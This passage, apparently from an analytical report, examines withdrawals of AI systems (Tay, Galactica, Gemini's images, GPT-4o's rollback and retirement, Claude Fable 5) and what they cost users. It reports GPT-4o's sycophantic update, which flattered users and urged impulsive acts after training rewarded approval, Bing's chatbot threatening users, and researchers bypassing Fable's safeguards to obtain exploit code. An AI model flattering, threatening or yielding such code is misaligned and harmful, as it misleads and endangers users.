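Google couldn't recall the pictures that users had already saved or posted either. It did put an invisible watermark, SynthID, in images made with Imagen 2. The watermark can help someone establish that a picture came from AI, which is useful if a false historical photograph starts circulating without its caption.

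On 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would start generating images of people again (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). The pause had lasted 188 days, about nine times as long as the feature had been available beforehand.

The return was also more cautious than the original launch. Google's *New in Gemini* said a new model, Imagen 3, would reach all users over the following days, but only paying subscribers could generate people at first, starting in English. In February, Google had given the feature to everybody for free. With a smaller group, it could look for problems before millions of people had access, much as Andrew Ng had wanted Meta to do with Galactica.

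Google listed improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises, technical improvements and "clear product principles" among its changes. An evaluation set is a fixed set of test requests that a company runs on each version of a system to compare the results. For Gemini, a useful set would need both requests where the people should vary and requests where they should not. Otherwise a team could fix the images of German soldiers by bringing back the old fault of drawing every doctor as a white man.

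The new version would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* presented the ban on identifiable people as new, although Raghavan had said in February that Google was already guarding against depictions of real people. These bans had little to do with the fault that caused the withdrawal, because images that gave people such as Vikings the wrong ethnicity usually showed neither identifiable people nor children.

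The bans made the feature narrower than before, so "restored" slightly overstates what returned. A teacher who wanted a cartoon of children crossing a road still couldn't get one from Gemini, even with a paid subscription. Google presumably thought that the risk of abusive pictures of children outweighed the value of such uses, which is a defensible choice.

Google published no figures on how often the new version got historical scenes right or refused requests for images of a particular ethnic group. It also changed the model, the tests and the rules together, so outsiders can't tell which change fixed which problem. Google sensibly warned that not every image would be perfect, but the warning didn't help users judge how much the feature had improved.

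### Stopping and repairing

The time each company took to stop its system is a very poor guide to how long it took to repair it:

| System | First wide complaint to withdrawal | What the company brought back | Time before it came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | About 10 hours at most | A different chatbot, Zo | About 8 months |
| Galactica's demo | Less than 2 days | Nothing | Still offline |
| Gemini's images of people | About 4 days at most | The same feature with a new model and tighter limits | 188 days |

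To repair a system, a company has to find the cause of the fault, change something, and check that the change works on requests nobody has tried yet. The checking can take much longer than the change. If Tay's main fault was a forgotten command, a programmer could have deleted it in minutes. But Lee had promised to anticipate what malicious people would try next, which is much harder because no test can show that a team has thought of everything.

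Galactica's main fault had no known fix in 2022. Meta could have added a search tool to check that each cited paper existed, which would have caught many invented references, but not a real paper cited for claims it didn't contain or a false explanation with no citation. The team could also have brought the demo back with a stronger warning and restricted access, since even an unreliable model can be useful to experts, but Meta chose to put its effort into Llama.

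Google's fault was more manageable, and the company had a stronger reason to fix it because it was protecting a consumer product from competitors. The repair still took about six months.

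## Later withdrawals measured the same way

Tay, Galactica's demo and Gemini's images of people were free, and almost nobody's work depended on them. In 2025 and 2026, companies withdrew AI models that had hundreds of millions of users, or that other firms were paying for and had built into their software. The same measures apply to these withdrawals: how old the system was, how fast the company switched it off, who depended on it, what they could use instead, how long it was gone, and who was left worse off.

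OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in three different ways within ten months. It had launched the model in May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT, so most people who used ChatGPT over the following year were talking to GPT-4o.

### Rolling back a GPT-4o update

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after launch without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The update that began to reach users on Thursday 24 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

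The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. During training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them in several ways, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early view was that the new score and some other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check, although each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone.

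OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem for much the same reason. The company gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the good user results. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". Sycophancy is harder to spot than Gemini's fault, which a single picture could expose, because one flattering reply can pass for ordinary kindness.

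Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback, replacing the released version with the previous one. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and that paying users would get it later that day.

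ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No earlier withdrawal had involved nearly as many people, but few of these users had any reason to object. They depended on ChatGPT, and perhaps on GPT-4o, but not on a version that was four days old, and the rollback returned them to the one they had used the week before. Most of the harm came from the flattering version while it was running, not from the rollback.

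OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A company could also undo a change without telling anybody. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that run their own models for customers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one the company had evaluated. Rollbacks may therefore be more common than the public record suggests, and the known ones probably over-represent faults that users had already noticed. One exception dates from June 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

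### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, together with seven other models. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quoted release notes according to which old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. He pointed out that there was no transition period, and the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model.

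OpenAI meant GPT-5 to simplify ChatGPT by making the choice of model automatic. Until then, users had chosen from a menu of models with names like o3 and o4-mini, and many had stuck with GPT-4o.

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when OpenAI withdrew it, and protests began within hours. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users complained that OpenAI had broken their carefully built routines, and others announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

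The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available by default on every paid plan, from $20 to $200 a month, according to VentureBeat. Free users did not get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

Many of the protesters used GPT-4o to write fiction, to role-play or to talk about their lives, and they had spent months learning how to get a certain kind of reply from it. GPT-5, which OpenAI had already given them at no extra cost, was newer, more capable and better at programming, but it did not reply in the way they wanted. A company that judges a fallback by its test scores can therefore badly underestimate what its users will lose.

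*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) concludes from the episode that regulators can control how a model behaves only until many people become attached to it, after which it is effectively too late. The quick restoration is good evidence that attachment makes a withdrawal harder. But the conclusion is too strong, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o again six months later and did not restore it.

### Retiring GPT-4o

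OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A retirement is the planned end of a model's service, usually because a newer model replaces it. Fifteen days' notice was not obviously "plenty" for people who had already asked for more time to move their work. OpenAI argued that it had built the warmth and creativity these users had missed into its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

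OpenAI doesn't say what the 0.1% is a percentage of. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so including them would make the share smaller than it was among people who had the option. The share could also represent many people: 700,000, if it applied to the 700 million weekly users that Willison mentions for August 2025.

Some customers could use GPT-4o for longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on business and education plans could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Developers could still reach it through the API. OpenAI has since given individual subscribers longer notice too, announcing in May 2026 that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90.

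Retirements are commercial decisions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o because it had newer models and most people had moved to them, not because it had discovered a danger. The reaction is good evidence of how much people depended on GPT-4o, but very weak evidence about whether OpenAI would switch off a popular model that was harming people.

A little evidence on that question comes from the period between the two removals. Shortly before the first removal, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it still brought the model back for paying users. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This was a partial withdrawal for safety reasons, closer to Google's pause than to a retirement. It also annoyed some of the same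 users. In about a fifth of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse this sort of interference with the model.

### Who protested, and what they had lost

Wu collected 61,846 posts from X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting rose sharply when OpenAI first removed the model in August and peaked around its final retirement in February. By then, OpenAI was reporting that hardly anybody still used the model.

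Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into categories that Wu had defined. About 57,400 posts were clear enough to sort, and 40% of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could have two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
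| The way the model talked and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Help with work, study or other tasks, and a history of working together | 11% |

Practical help comes last among the main reasons. Lai found the same order in a smaller set of 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. Roughly 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One creative professional who depended on it for work called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business".

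The two studies may understate the damage to work, because a firm whose software broke would be more likely to write to OpenAI than to post under a hashtag. But they show a kind of loss that hardly came up with Tay, Galactica or Gemini. In the cost formula used earlier, it belongs under the daily loss to each dependent, although nobody has a good way to price it.

In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, protesters wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. They asked for compensation or some other specific remedy in only 311 posts, about 1%.

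Wu's sample is large, but it can't show how most users felt. People chose to post under a hashtag that already expressed one side's view, so anybody who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change is missing. Accounts averaged about ten posts each, so a few thousand committed people produced the whole collection. It also leaves out posts that users deleted or made private before Wu collected them.

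The categories are also less reliable than the exact percentages suggest. Wu had completed only a preliminary check of the reasons, using 200 posts, five AI models and one human reader. Agreement between the human reader and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on the six main reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu had not yet checked the sorting of demands in this way. Lai's categories are more dependable because two people read every post, but those posts came from only 381 accounts. It is safe to conclude that some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o and that many of them felt OpenAI had treated them unfairly, but neither study shows how many such users there were.

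### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled it for all users three days later, on 12 June. Galactica's demo had lasted about as long, but unlike the demo, Claude Fable 5 was a product Anthropic was selling.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers to Anthropic's paid plans could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June. Businesses could also get it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's announcement, AWS (2026), recommended it for professional work in finance, law, sales and engineering, and for long tasks it could carry out unsupervised.

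Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off all of them. Fortune (2026) reported that both models were off by late that night.

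Customers therefore had no notice. Anthropic had at most a few hours, and the letter contained no details of the security concern behind it.

The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it had tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable in particular. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

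Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness. That number is presumably how many people could have used Fable. The company didn't say how many had used it in three days.

For most purposes, customers had a good fallback, because all other Claude models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which they had been using until that Tuesday. A firm that had switched to Fable by changing a model's name in its software could change it back. But Anthropic no longer had an equivalent model to sell to firms that had started projects because Fable could work unsupervised for long periods.

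Anthropic apologised for the disruption but published no figures on its cost to customers or the company, and others reported little. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, wrote that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. It added that business contracts which guarantee a level of service do not usually cover an interruption ordered by a government. If that is right, many business customers had to absorb their own losses. They may also have new costs, because Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

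In an article on the risks to Anthropic's planned stock market listing, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. Both suggestions are guesses about future effects that the cost formula counts as lost market position.

The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on the three cloud platforms as soon as it could. Fable had been gone for 19 days, although *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives a slightly shorter figure. Gemini's images of people were gone for almost ten times as long. Anthropic had a reason to hurry because paying customers were waiting, but it also had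 much less to fix.

The repair was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks those it flags as dangerous. According to Anthropic, it stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests, especially in ordinary programming. Fable passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Customers therefore still had slightly less use of the model after it returned, much as Gemini's users got back a feature that generated images of fewer kinds of people.

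Subscribers also lost part of their trial period, at least at first. Anthropic had offered them Fable at no extra charge for two weeks, but they had it for only parts of four days before it was withdrawn. When Fable returned, the company offered seven more days and limited its use to half of each subscriber's weekly allowance. TweakTown complained about this in *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. Anthropic later extended the offer to 12 July. From 20 July it included Fable permanently in its more expensive plans and gave subscribers on the cheaper ones a single $100 credit. Willison (2026) attributed this mostly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the credit was probably not meant as compensation for June.

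### Retired models in other people's software

Developers who build on a hosted model can't keep a copy of it, so after the shutdown date every request fails until they change their program. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how developers coped.

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program's code) that mentioned moving away from a retired model. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements officially announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that were already shut down. Two people read a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% actually moved away from the model. The rest were mostly updates to lists or documentation, or moves in the other direction, and Kim adjusted the estimates for these.

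After that adjustment, an estimated 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median migration was 39 days late. Developers who had been through one retirement were no more likely to migrate in time for the next.

A late change doesn't always mean something had broken. Of the genuine late migrations the two readers examined, 40% were repairs to working products, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and the rest were tidying up. Some of the programs were probably not in use. Together, the two figures suggest that roughly a third of all migrations were emergency repairs, which is a lot for an event the provider had announced in advance.

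Some programs failed without anybody noticing. An application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its code hid the error and returned a default answer. The developer of another program discovered that its AI analysis had not worked for weeks. These failures affected users first, and the users didn't know it.

Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days, and 89% of migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and only 13% were late. But the longer notice may not explain the whole difference, because leaving that service meant rewriting part of the program, which may itself have made developers plan ahead. For the OpenAI models retired with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, which is not clearly better than Anthropic's 89% with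 shorter notice.

The size of the change depended mostly on what the application did with the model:

| How the application used the model | Share of migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only sent prompts | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| The model could call tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| The model drew on a store of documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| The developer had trained the model further | 2% | 14 | 693 |

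For most developers, the change itself was tiny. The last row differs because extra training applies only to the model that received it, so the developer has to repeat it on the replacement. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 migrations. In the smaller sample that the two readers checked, the three more complicated kinds of application needed 224 to 411 lines, so "a few hundred" is a safer summary.

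Counting lines also leaves out testing. A developer can replace one model's name with another in a minute, but finding out whether the new model answers as well can take days. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a test suite for this. Many developers probably skipped the testing, which would have left their users to discover any decline in quality.

Few customers left the company that had retired their model. Of the migrations that named a new model, 8% went to a different provider, and another 16% kept the first provider and added a second. Kim calls a retirement a "forced upgrade funnel". The real share of customers who left may be higher, because the data doesn't include people who abandoned their projects. It also leaves out most companies, because they keep their code private.

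The provider decides when a model stops, but developers do the repairs and their users put up with the failures. Nearly all the visible customers stay, so the provider loses little income and has little financial reason to wait for them. Kim points out that giving longer notice wouldn't lose the provider many customers either. But it would keep an old model running longer on processors that newer models could use. When Altman brought back some of the older models in August 2025, he limited GPT-4.5 to the most expensive plan because it needed so many processors.

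These figures come from retirements that providers announced weeks or months ahead. A company that discovered a serious danger could not wait that long, so an even larger share of its customers would probably be unprepared. Fable's customers were all unprepared, but they had only recently switched from the model they went back to.

### The cases side by side

Of the later withdrawals in the table, only the April 2025 rollback was a company's own response to harmful behaviour. OpenAI removed and retired GPT-4o as product decisions, and the US government ordered Fable's withdrawal. For the three early cases, "Time to switch off" is counted from the first widespread complaint; for the rollback, from when OpenAI concluded that something was wrong; and for Fable, from the government's order. For planned withdrawals, the column gives the notice period instead.

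| Withdrawal | Age | Time to switch off | Dependents | Fallback | How long it was gone | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | About 16 hours | About 10 hours at most | None known | Other chatbots | For good, apart from one accident | Microsoft, which lost its experiment |
| Galactica's demo, 2022 | About 2 days | Less than 2 days | None known | Search engines; the downloadable model | Still offline | Meta's team; researchers who couldn't run the model themselves |
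| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | 21 days | About 4 days at most | None known | The rest of Gemini; other image generators | 188 days | Users, a little each |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 days | About 2 days | 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT, few of them attached to the update | The previous version | For good | OpenAI, which had to carry out the rollback |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | 451 days | No notice | Many regular users; no count | GPT-5 | Up to 5 days for paying users; for good for free users | Users; OpenAI, through some cancelled subscriptions |
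| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | 641 days | 15 days' notice | 0.1% of users on a given day | Newer GPT-5 models; GPT-4o through the API | For good in ChatGPT | The remaining users |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | A few hours | Paying customers; no count | Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 days, and longer on the cloud platforms | Customers and Anthropic; no figures |
| Models retired from APIs, 2024–2026 | Varies | Mostly 2 months' to a year's notice | Developers and the users of their software | Usually the same company's next model | For good | Developers and their users |

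## Whether being early explains the low cost

Microsoft, Meta and Google each withdrew something that was at most three weeks old and that almost nobody depended on. A withdrawal can be early in the history of AI, early in the life of a product, or early in the sense that nobody has come to rely on the product yet. These often coincide, but only the last has an obvious connection with the low cost of these withdrawals.

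### The argument from dependence

The argument that early withdrawals are easier has three steps:

1. The longer a system is available and the more people use it, the more dependents it has.
2. The more dependents a system has, the more it costs to withdraw.
3. The more a withdrawal costs, the less willing the maker is to carry it out.

If all three are true, a company can easily withdraw a release at first but will find it harder over time, so it may keep a system in service if a fault is discovered late.

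O'Brien and colleagues apply this to AI. They worry that companies will become less willing to pull their models once many applications rely on them. They note that Tay and Galactica went offline before accumulating "significant downstream dependencies".

They expect the problem to get worse as more people adopt the models and use them for more sensitive work. Somebody who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas loses little when it is withdrawn, but people could die if an emergency service relied on the same model to sort calls. Customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators could then push to keep a model running. A regulator that would normally demand the withdrawal of a faulty model might hesitate if hospitals had nothing to replace it with.

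### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the same difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes his summary in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

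*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not predict the air pollution or the effects on society. Later generations could see the damage, but by then so many other technologies had developed around the car that changing one meant changing all of them.

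Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should do little damage and be quick and cheap to find and fix. Putting Tay online met this standard fairly well, because unpaid strangers exposed the fault within hours and Microsoft could switch the bot off. Releasing Galactica's weights met it poorly because Meta could not undo the release, though it seems to have done little harm.

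Croy objects that staying able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial. This objection is weaker for hosted AI, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off at no extra cost. But the objection still applies to keeping an old model ready as a fallback, which takes up processors that could earn money running a new one, for an emergency that may never come.

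Croy also doubts that people are ever completely ignorant about a new technology. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anybody in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. The early AI failures fit this view, since Meta and Microsoft knew roughly what could go wrong but underestimated it. Meta's researchers had measured how often Galactica cited the wrong paper, and Microsoft had expected people to bait Tay.

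*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, raises the further objection that the dilemma in its most extreme form would make it impossible to control any technology, which the past few decades refute. Industrial countries did clean up their cars, though only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the roads. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the worst case, has harmed far fewer people than its critics expected. The article attributes this partly to the small number of plants, which skilled organisations run with several layers of safeguards. It also warns that catching up late works only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible.

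Hosted AI resembles nuclear power in one helpful way, because a few companies run the most widely used models and can change them centrally. But the article also lists the technologies that societies have found hardest to manage, including those whose risks depend heavily on how people respond to them and those with broad, poorly defined abilities. Both descriptions fit a general chatbot, so the good record of reactors and aircraft is only mildly reassuring.

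Other critics accused Collingridge of treating technology and society as separate. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report his "somewhat defensive" reply that the story of technology obviously includes its social side. They also complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to ignore the rest of his work. Collingridge thought competition, dogmatic experts and sheer scale could make a technology hard to change, whether or not many things depended on it. Competition does this when rivals all focus on improving the same design and stop considering alternatives.

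### How dependents accumulate

People don't come to depend on a model just because time passes. After more than three and a half years, Galactica's largest model was getting only about 700 downloads a month, while ChatGPT gained an average of about 1.6 million users a day in its first two months.

A new model can also have a huge number of users from the start if the company puts it into an existing product. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o started that way, but hardly anybody minded when OpenAI withdrew it after four days. The later protests over GPT-4o itself came from people who had formed habits around it, and the number of users is a poor measure of such habits.

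The number of people who depend on a system can also fall. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, nearly all its users had switched to newer models, so withdrawing it probably disrupted fewer people than it would have a year earlier. The first step of the argument is therefore true of a successful product while it is growing, but age is only a rough guide to how many people depend on a system.

### Why dependents may not deter the maker

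Most of the cost of a withdrawal can fall on people who have no say in the decision. In the earlier invented example of a paid service, a 30-day withdrawal cost $210 million in total. Customers bore $170 million of this, and the maker bore $40 million in lost revenue, penalties and weaker market position. If the maker also had to compensate customers for a tenth of their losses, its own cost would rise to $57 million, and a company that considered only its own interests would ignore the other $153 million.

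O'Brien and colleagues describe how customers' losses can also harm the company. Broken applications damage its reputation, customers may move to a competitor during a long interruption, and some may have a legal claim if their contracts don't allow the company to cut off the model. These effects can be weak. Kim's study of retired models found that only 8% of developers' migrations went to a different provider, although those developers had advance notice and usually a replacement from the same company.

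The argument also leaves out the cost of not withdrawing, which can grow with the number of users too. Suppose withdrawing a system would cost a company $2 per user, and leaving the fault in place would cost $3 per user in complaints and lawsuits. The company should withdraw the system whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Having more users changes the decision only if users also come to rely on the system so heavily that withdrawing it costs more than $3 each.

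A humiliating newspaper story does a company about the same damage whether a thousand people use the product or a million. If embarrassment is the main reason to withdraw a system, each new user makes it harder to withdraw but adds little to the damage from keeping it. Tay, Galactica and Gemini's images of people were mostly embarrassing, so the dependence argument suits them fairly well. It is less convincing for a fault that injures users, since the number of injuries would grow with the number of users.

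### Two faulty chatbots that stayed online

OpenAI launched ChatGPT thirteen days after Meta paused Galactica's demo. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI left it running. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI admitted the problem in its launch announcement and said that fixing it would be "challenging". Joelle Pineau told the same outlet that Galactica had made things up less than other models because it had learned from scientific literature. If those models include ChatGPT, Meta withdrew the more accurate system, but the article gives no figures to support her claim.

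Nobody depended on ChatGPT on its first day, so dependence can't explain why OpenAI didn't withdraw it immediately. Expectations probably mattered more, since Meta had advertised that Galactica would give relevant references, while OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT sometimes got things wrong. Language models were also OpenAI's main business, whereas Meta's management had other priorities at the time. Within a few months ChatGPT had a vast number of users, and their dependence on it may well have become a reason to keep it.

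Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a better comparison for Tay, because the same company made both. Microsoft opened the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to people from a waiting list on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love for Kevin Roose, a reporter at The New York Times. These conversations were at least as disturbing as most of Tay's posts, and the press covered them widely.

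This time Microsoft limited the bot and kept it online. About ten days after launch, it capped conversations at five turns and made the bot end the chat if somebody asked about its feelings. Microsoft said long sessions could confuse the model, so the cap targeted the conditions in which the fault appeared. People could still use the bot for ordinary questions. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, credited preparation with keeping red tape to a minimum during the repair.

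Some furious users called the restricted chatbot useless and accused Microsoft of having "lobotomized" it, although none of them could have used the public version for more than about ten days. Microsoft later relaxed the limit in stages, eventually to 30 turns per conversation. People can evidently get attached to a chatbot very quickly, but these users were too few and too new to explain why Microsoft kept the bot. The company hoped to win searches from Google with it, and switching it off would have ended that attempt just as it was attracting attention.

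Tay had offered no such prize, so Microsoft had little to gain from risking a quick return. Microsoft may also have treated the two chatbots differently because Tay insulted people in public, while Bing's chatbot did so in private conversations. Even so, it's hard to explain the difference by how many people depended on each chatbot.

### New features that companies dropped in 2026

In July 2026, Meta and Google each dropped a new AI feature within days. If withdrawals had been easy only in the early years of AI, companies should have found them much harder by then.

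Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image in its chatbot on 7 July. One feature let people make pictures based on public Instagram accounts unless the owners opted out. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, called anything less than a clear opt-in "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that the talent agency CAA also criticised the feature. On 10 July Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

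The strongest objections to Meta's feature came from people whose pictures it could use, many of whom had presumably never tried it. The feature could harm anyone with a public Instagram account, but hardly anyone could have come to depend on it in three days. Removing it could therefore placate far more people than it would disappoint.

At the end of the month, Google let users of Google Earth generate AI pictures on top of its satellite images. Researchers complained that people could use the tool for disinformation, and so did specialists in open-source intelligence, who use public material such as satellite pictures to work out what is happening in the world (The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026)). Bonifacic's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) reports that the feature lasted less than a day.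 The withdrawal was a pause, since TechRadar's *After users 'violate' Google's policies with misinformation, it pulls AI image generation* quotes Google as saying that it would work on "stronger guardrails" in the meantime.

People who depend on a product can be the first to demand that its maker remove a bad addition to it, so they don't always stand in the way of a withdrawal. In the Google Earth case, some of the critics needed reliable satellite pictures for their work, and the new tool threatened to make such pictures harder to trust.

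*Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) treats the two cases as part of a trend. (The article says Meta's tool lasted a week, but Meta's statement came only three days after the launch.) Neither company has published what its withdrawal cost. But both had large AI businesses by then and could still withdraw a new feature almost overnight, so the low cost of the early withdrawals did not depend on AI being new.

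A product's youth doesn't guarantee a cheap withdrawal either, as Claude Fable 5 showed when it already had paying customers after three days.

### Weighing the explanations

At least four things other than the number of dependents could explain why companies withdrew some systems and kept others. A company may have had little money at stake, felt less pressure from competitors, needed to remove only a narrow feature, or faced a fault so visible that it had no choice. This table compares the cases in which the maker itself decided. The entries for importance are judgements, because the companies have not published figures.

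| System | What the maker did | Dependents when complaints spread | Importance to the maker's business | Who could see the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Withdrew it | None known | Low | Anybody on Twitter |
| Galactica's demo, 2022 | Withdrew it | None known | Low | Users, and anybody they showed |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Kept it | None at launch, though users came quickly | High | Users, and anybody they showed |
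| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Kept it with limits | Few, after about ten days | High | Users, and anybody they showed |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Paused one feature | None known | Low for the feature, high for the app | Users, and anybody they showed |
| Meta's images from Instagram accounts, 2026 | Removed one feature | None known | Low | Anybody who read how it worked |
| Google Earth's AI pictures, 2026 | Paused one feature | None known | Low | Users, and anybody they showed |

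The number of dependents hardly distinguishes the systems that companies kept from those they withdrew, because ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot had few or none when their faults first became known. Importance to the business distinguishes them much better. OpenAI and Microsoft badly wanted the products they kept to succeed, while the withdrawn systems were ones their companies could easily do without.

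Dependents can still influence a decision before they exist, because a company values a new product largely for the people it expects to rely on it later. Whatever the companies' motives, users lost little in the five withdrawals because they had not yet built anything around the systems. The lack of dependents explains these small losses well, but it is a weaker explanation of why the companies were willing to withdraw the systems.

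Competition can make withdrawing a model riskier for its maker but easier on its users. O'Brien and colleagues fear that a cautious company that withdraws a model will lose customers to less cautious rivals, and Microsoft's rivalry with Google probably did make it keener to keep Bing's chatbot. But a rival's product also gives users a fallback. A user who could switch from Gemini to another image generator in five minutes had little reason to complain, though Google had more reason to worry that the user wouldn't come back.

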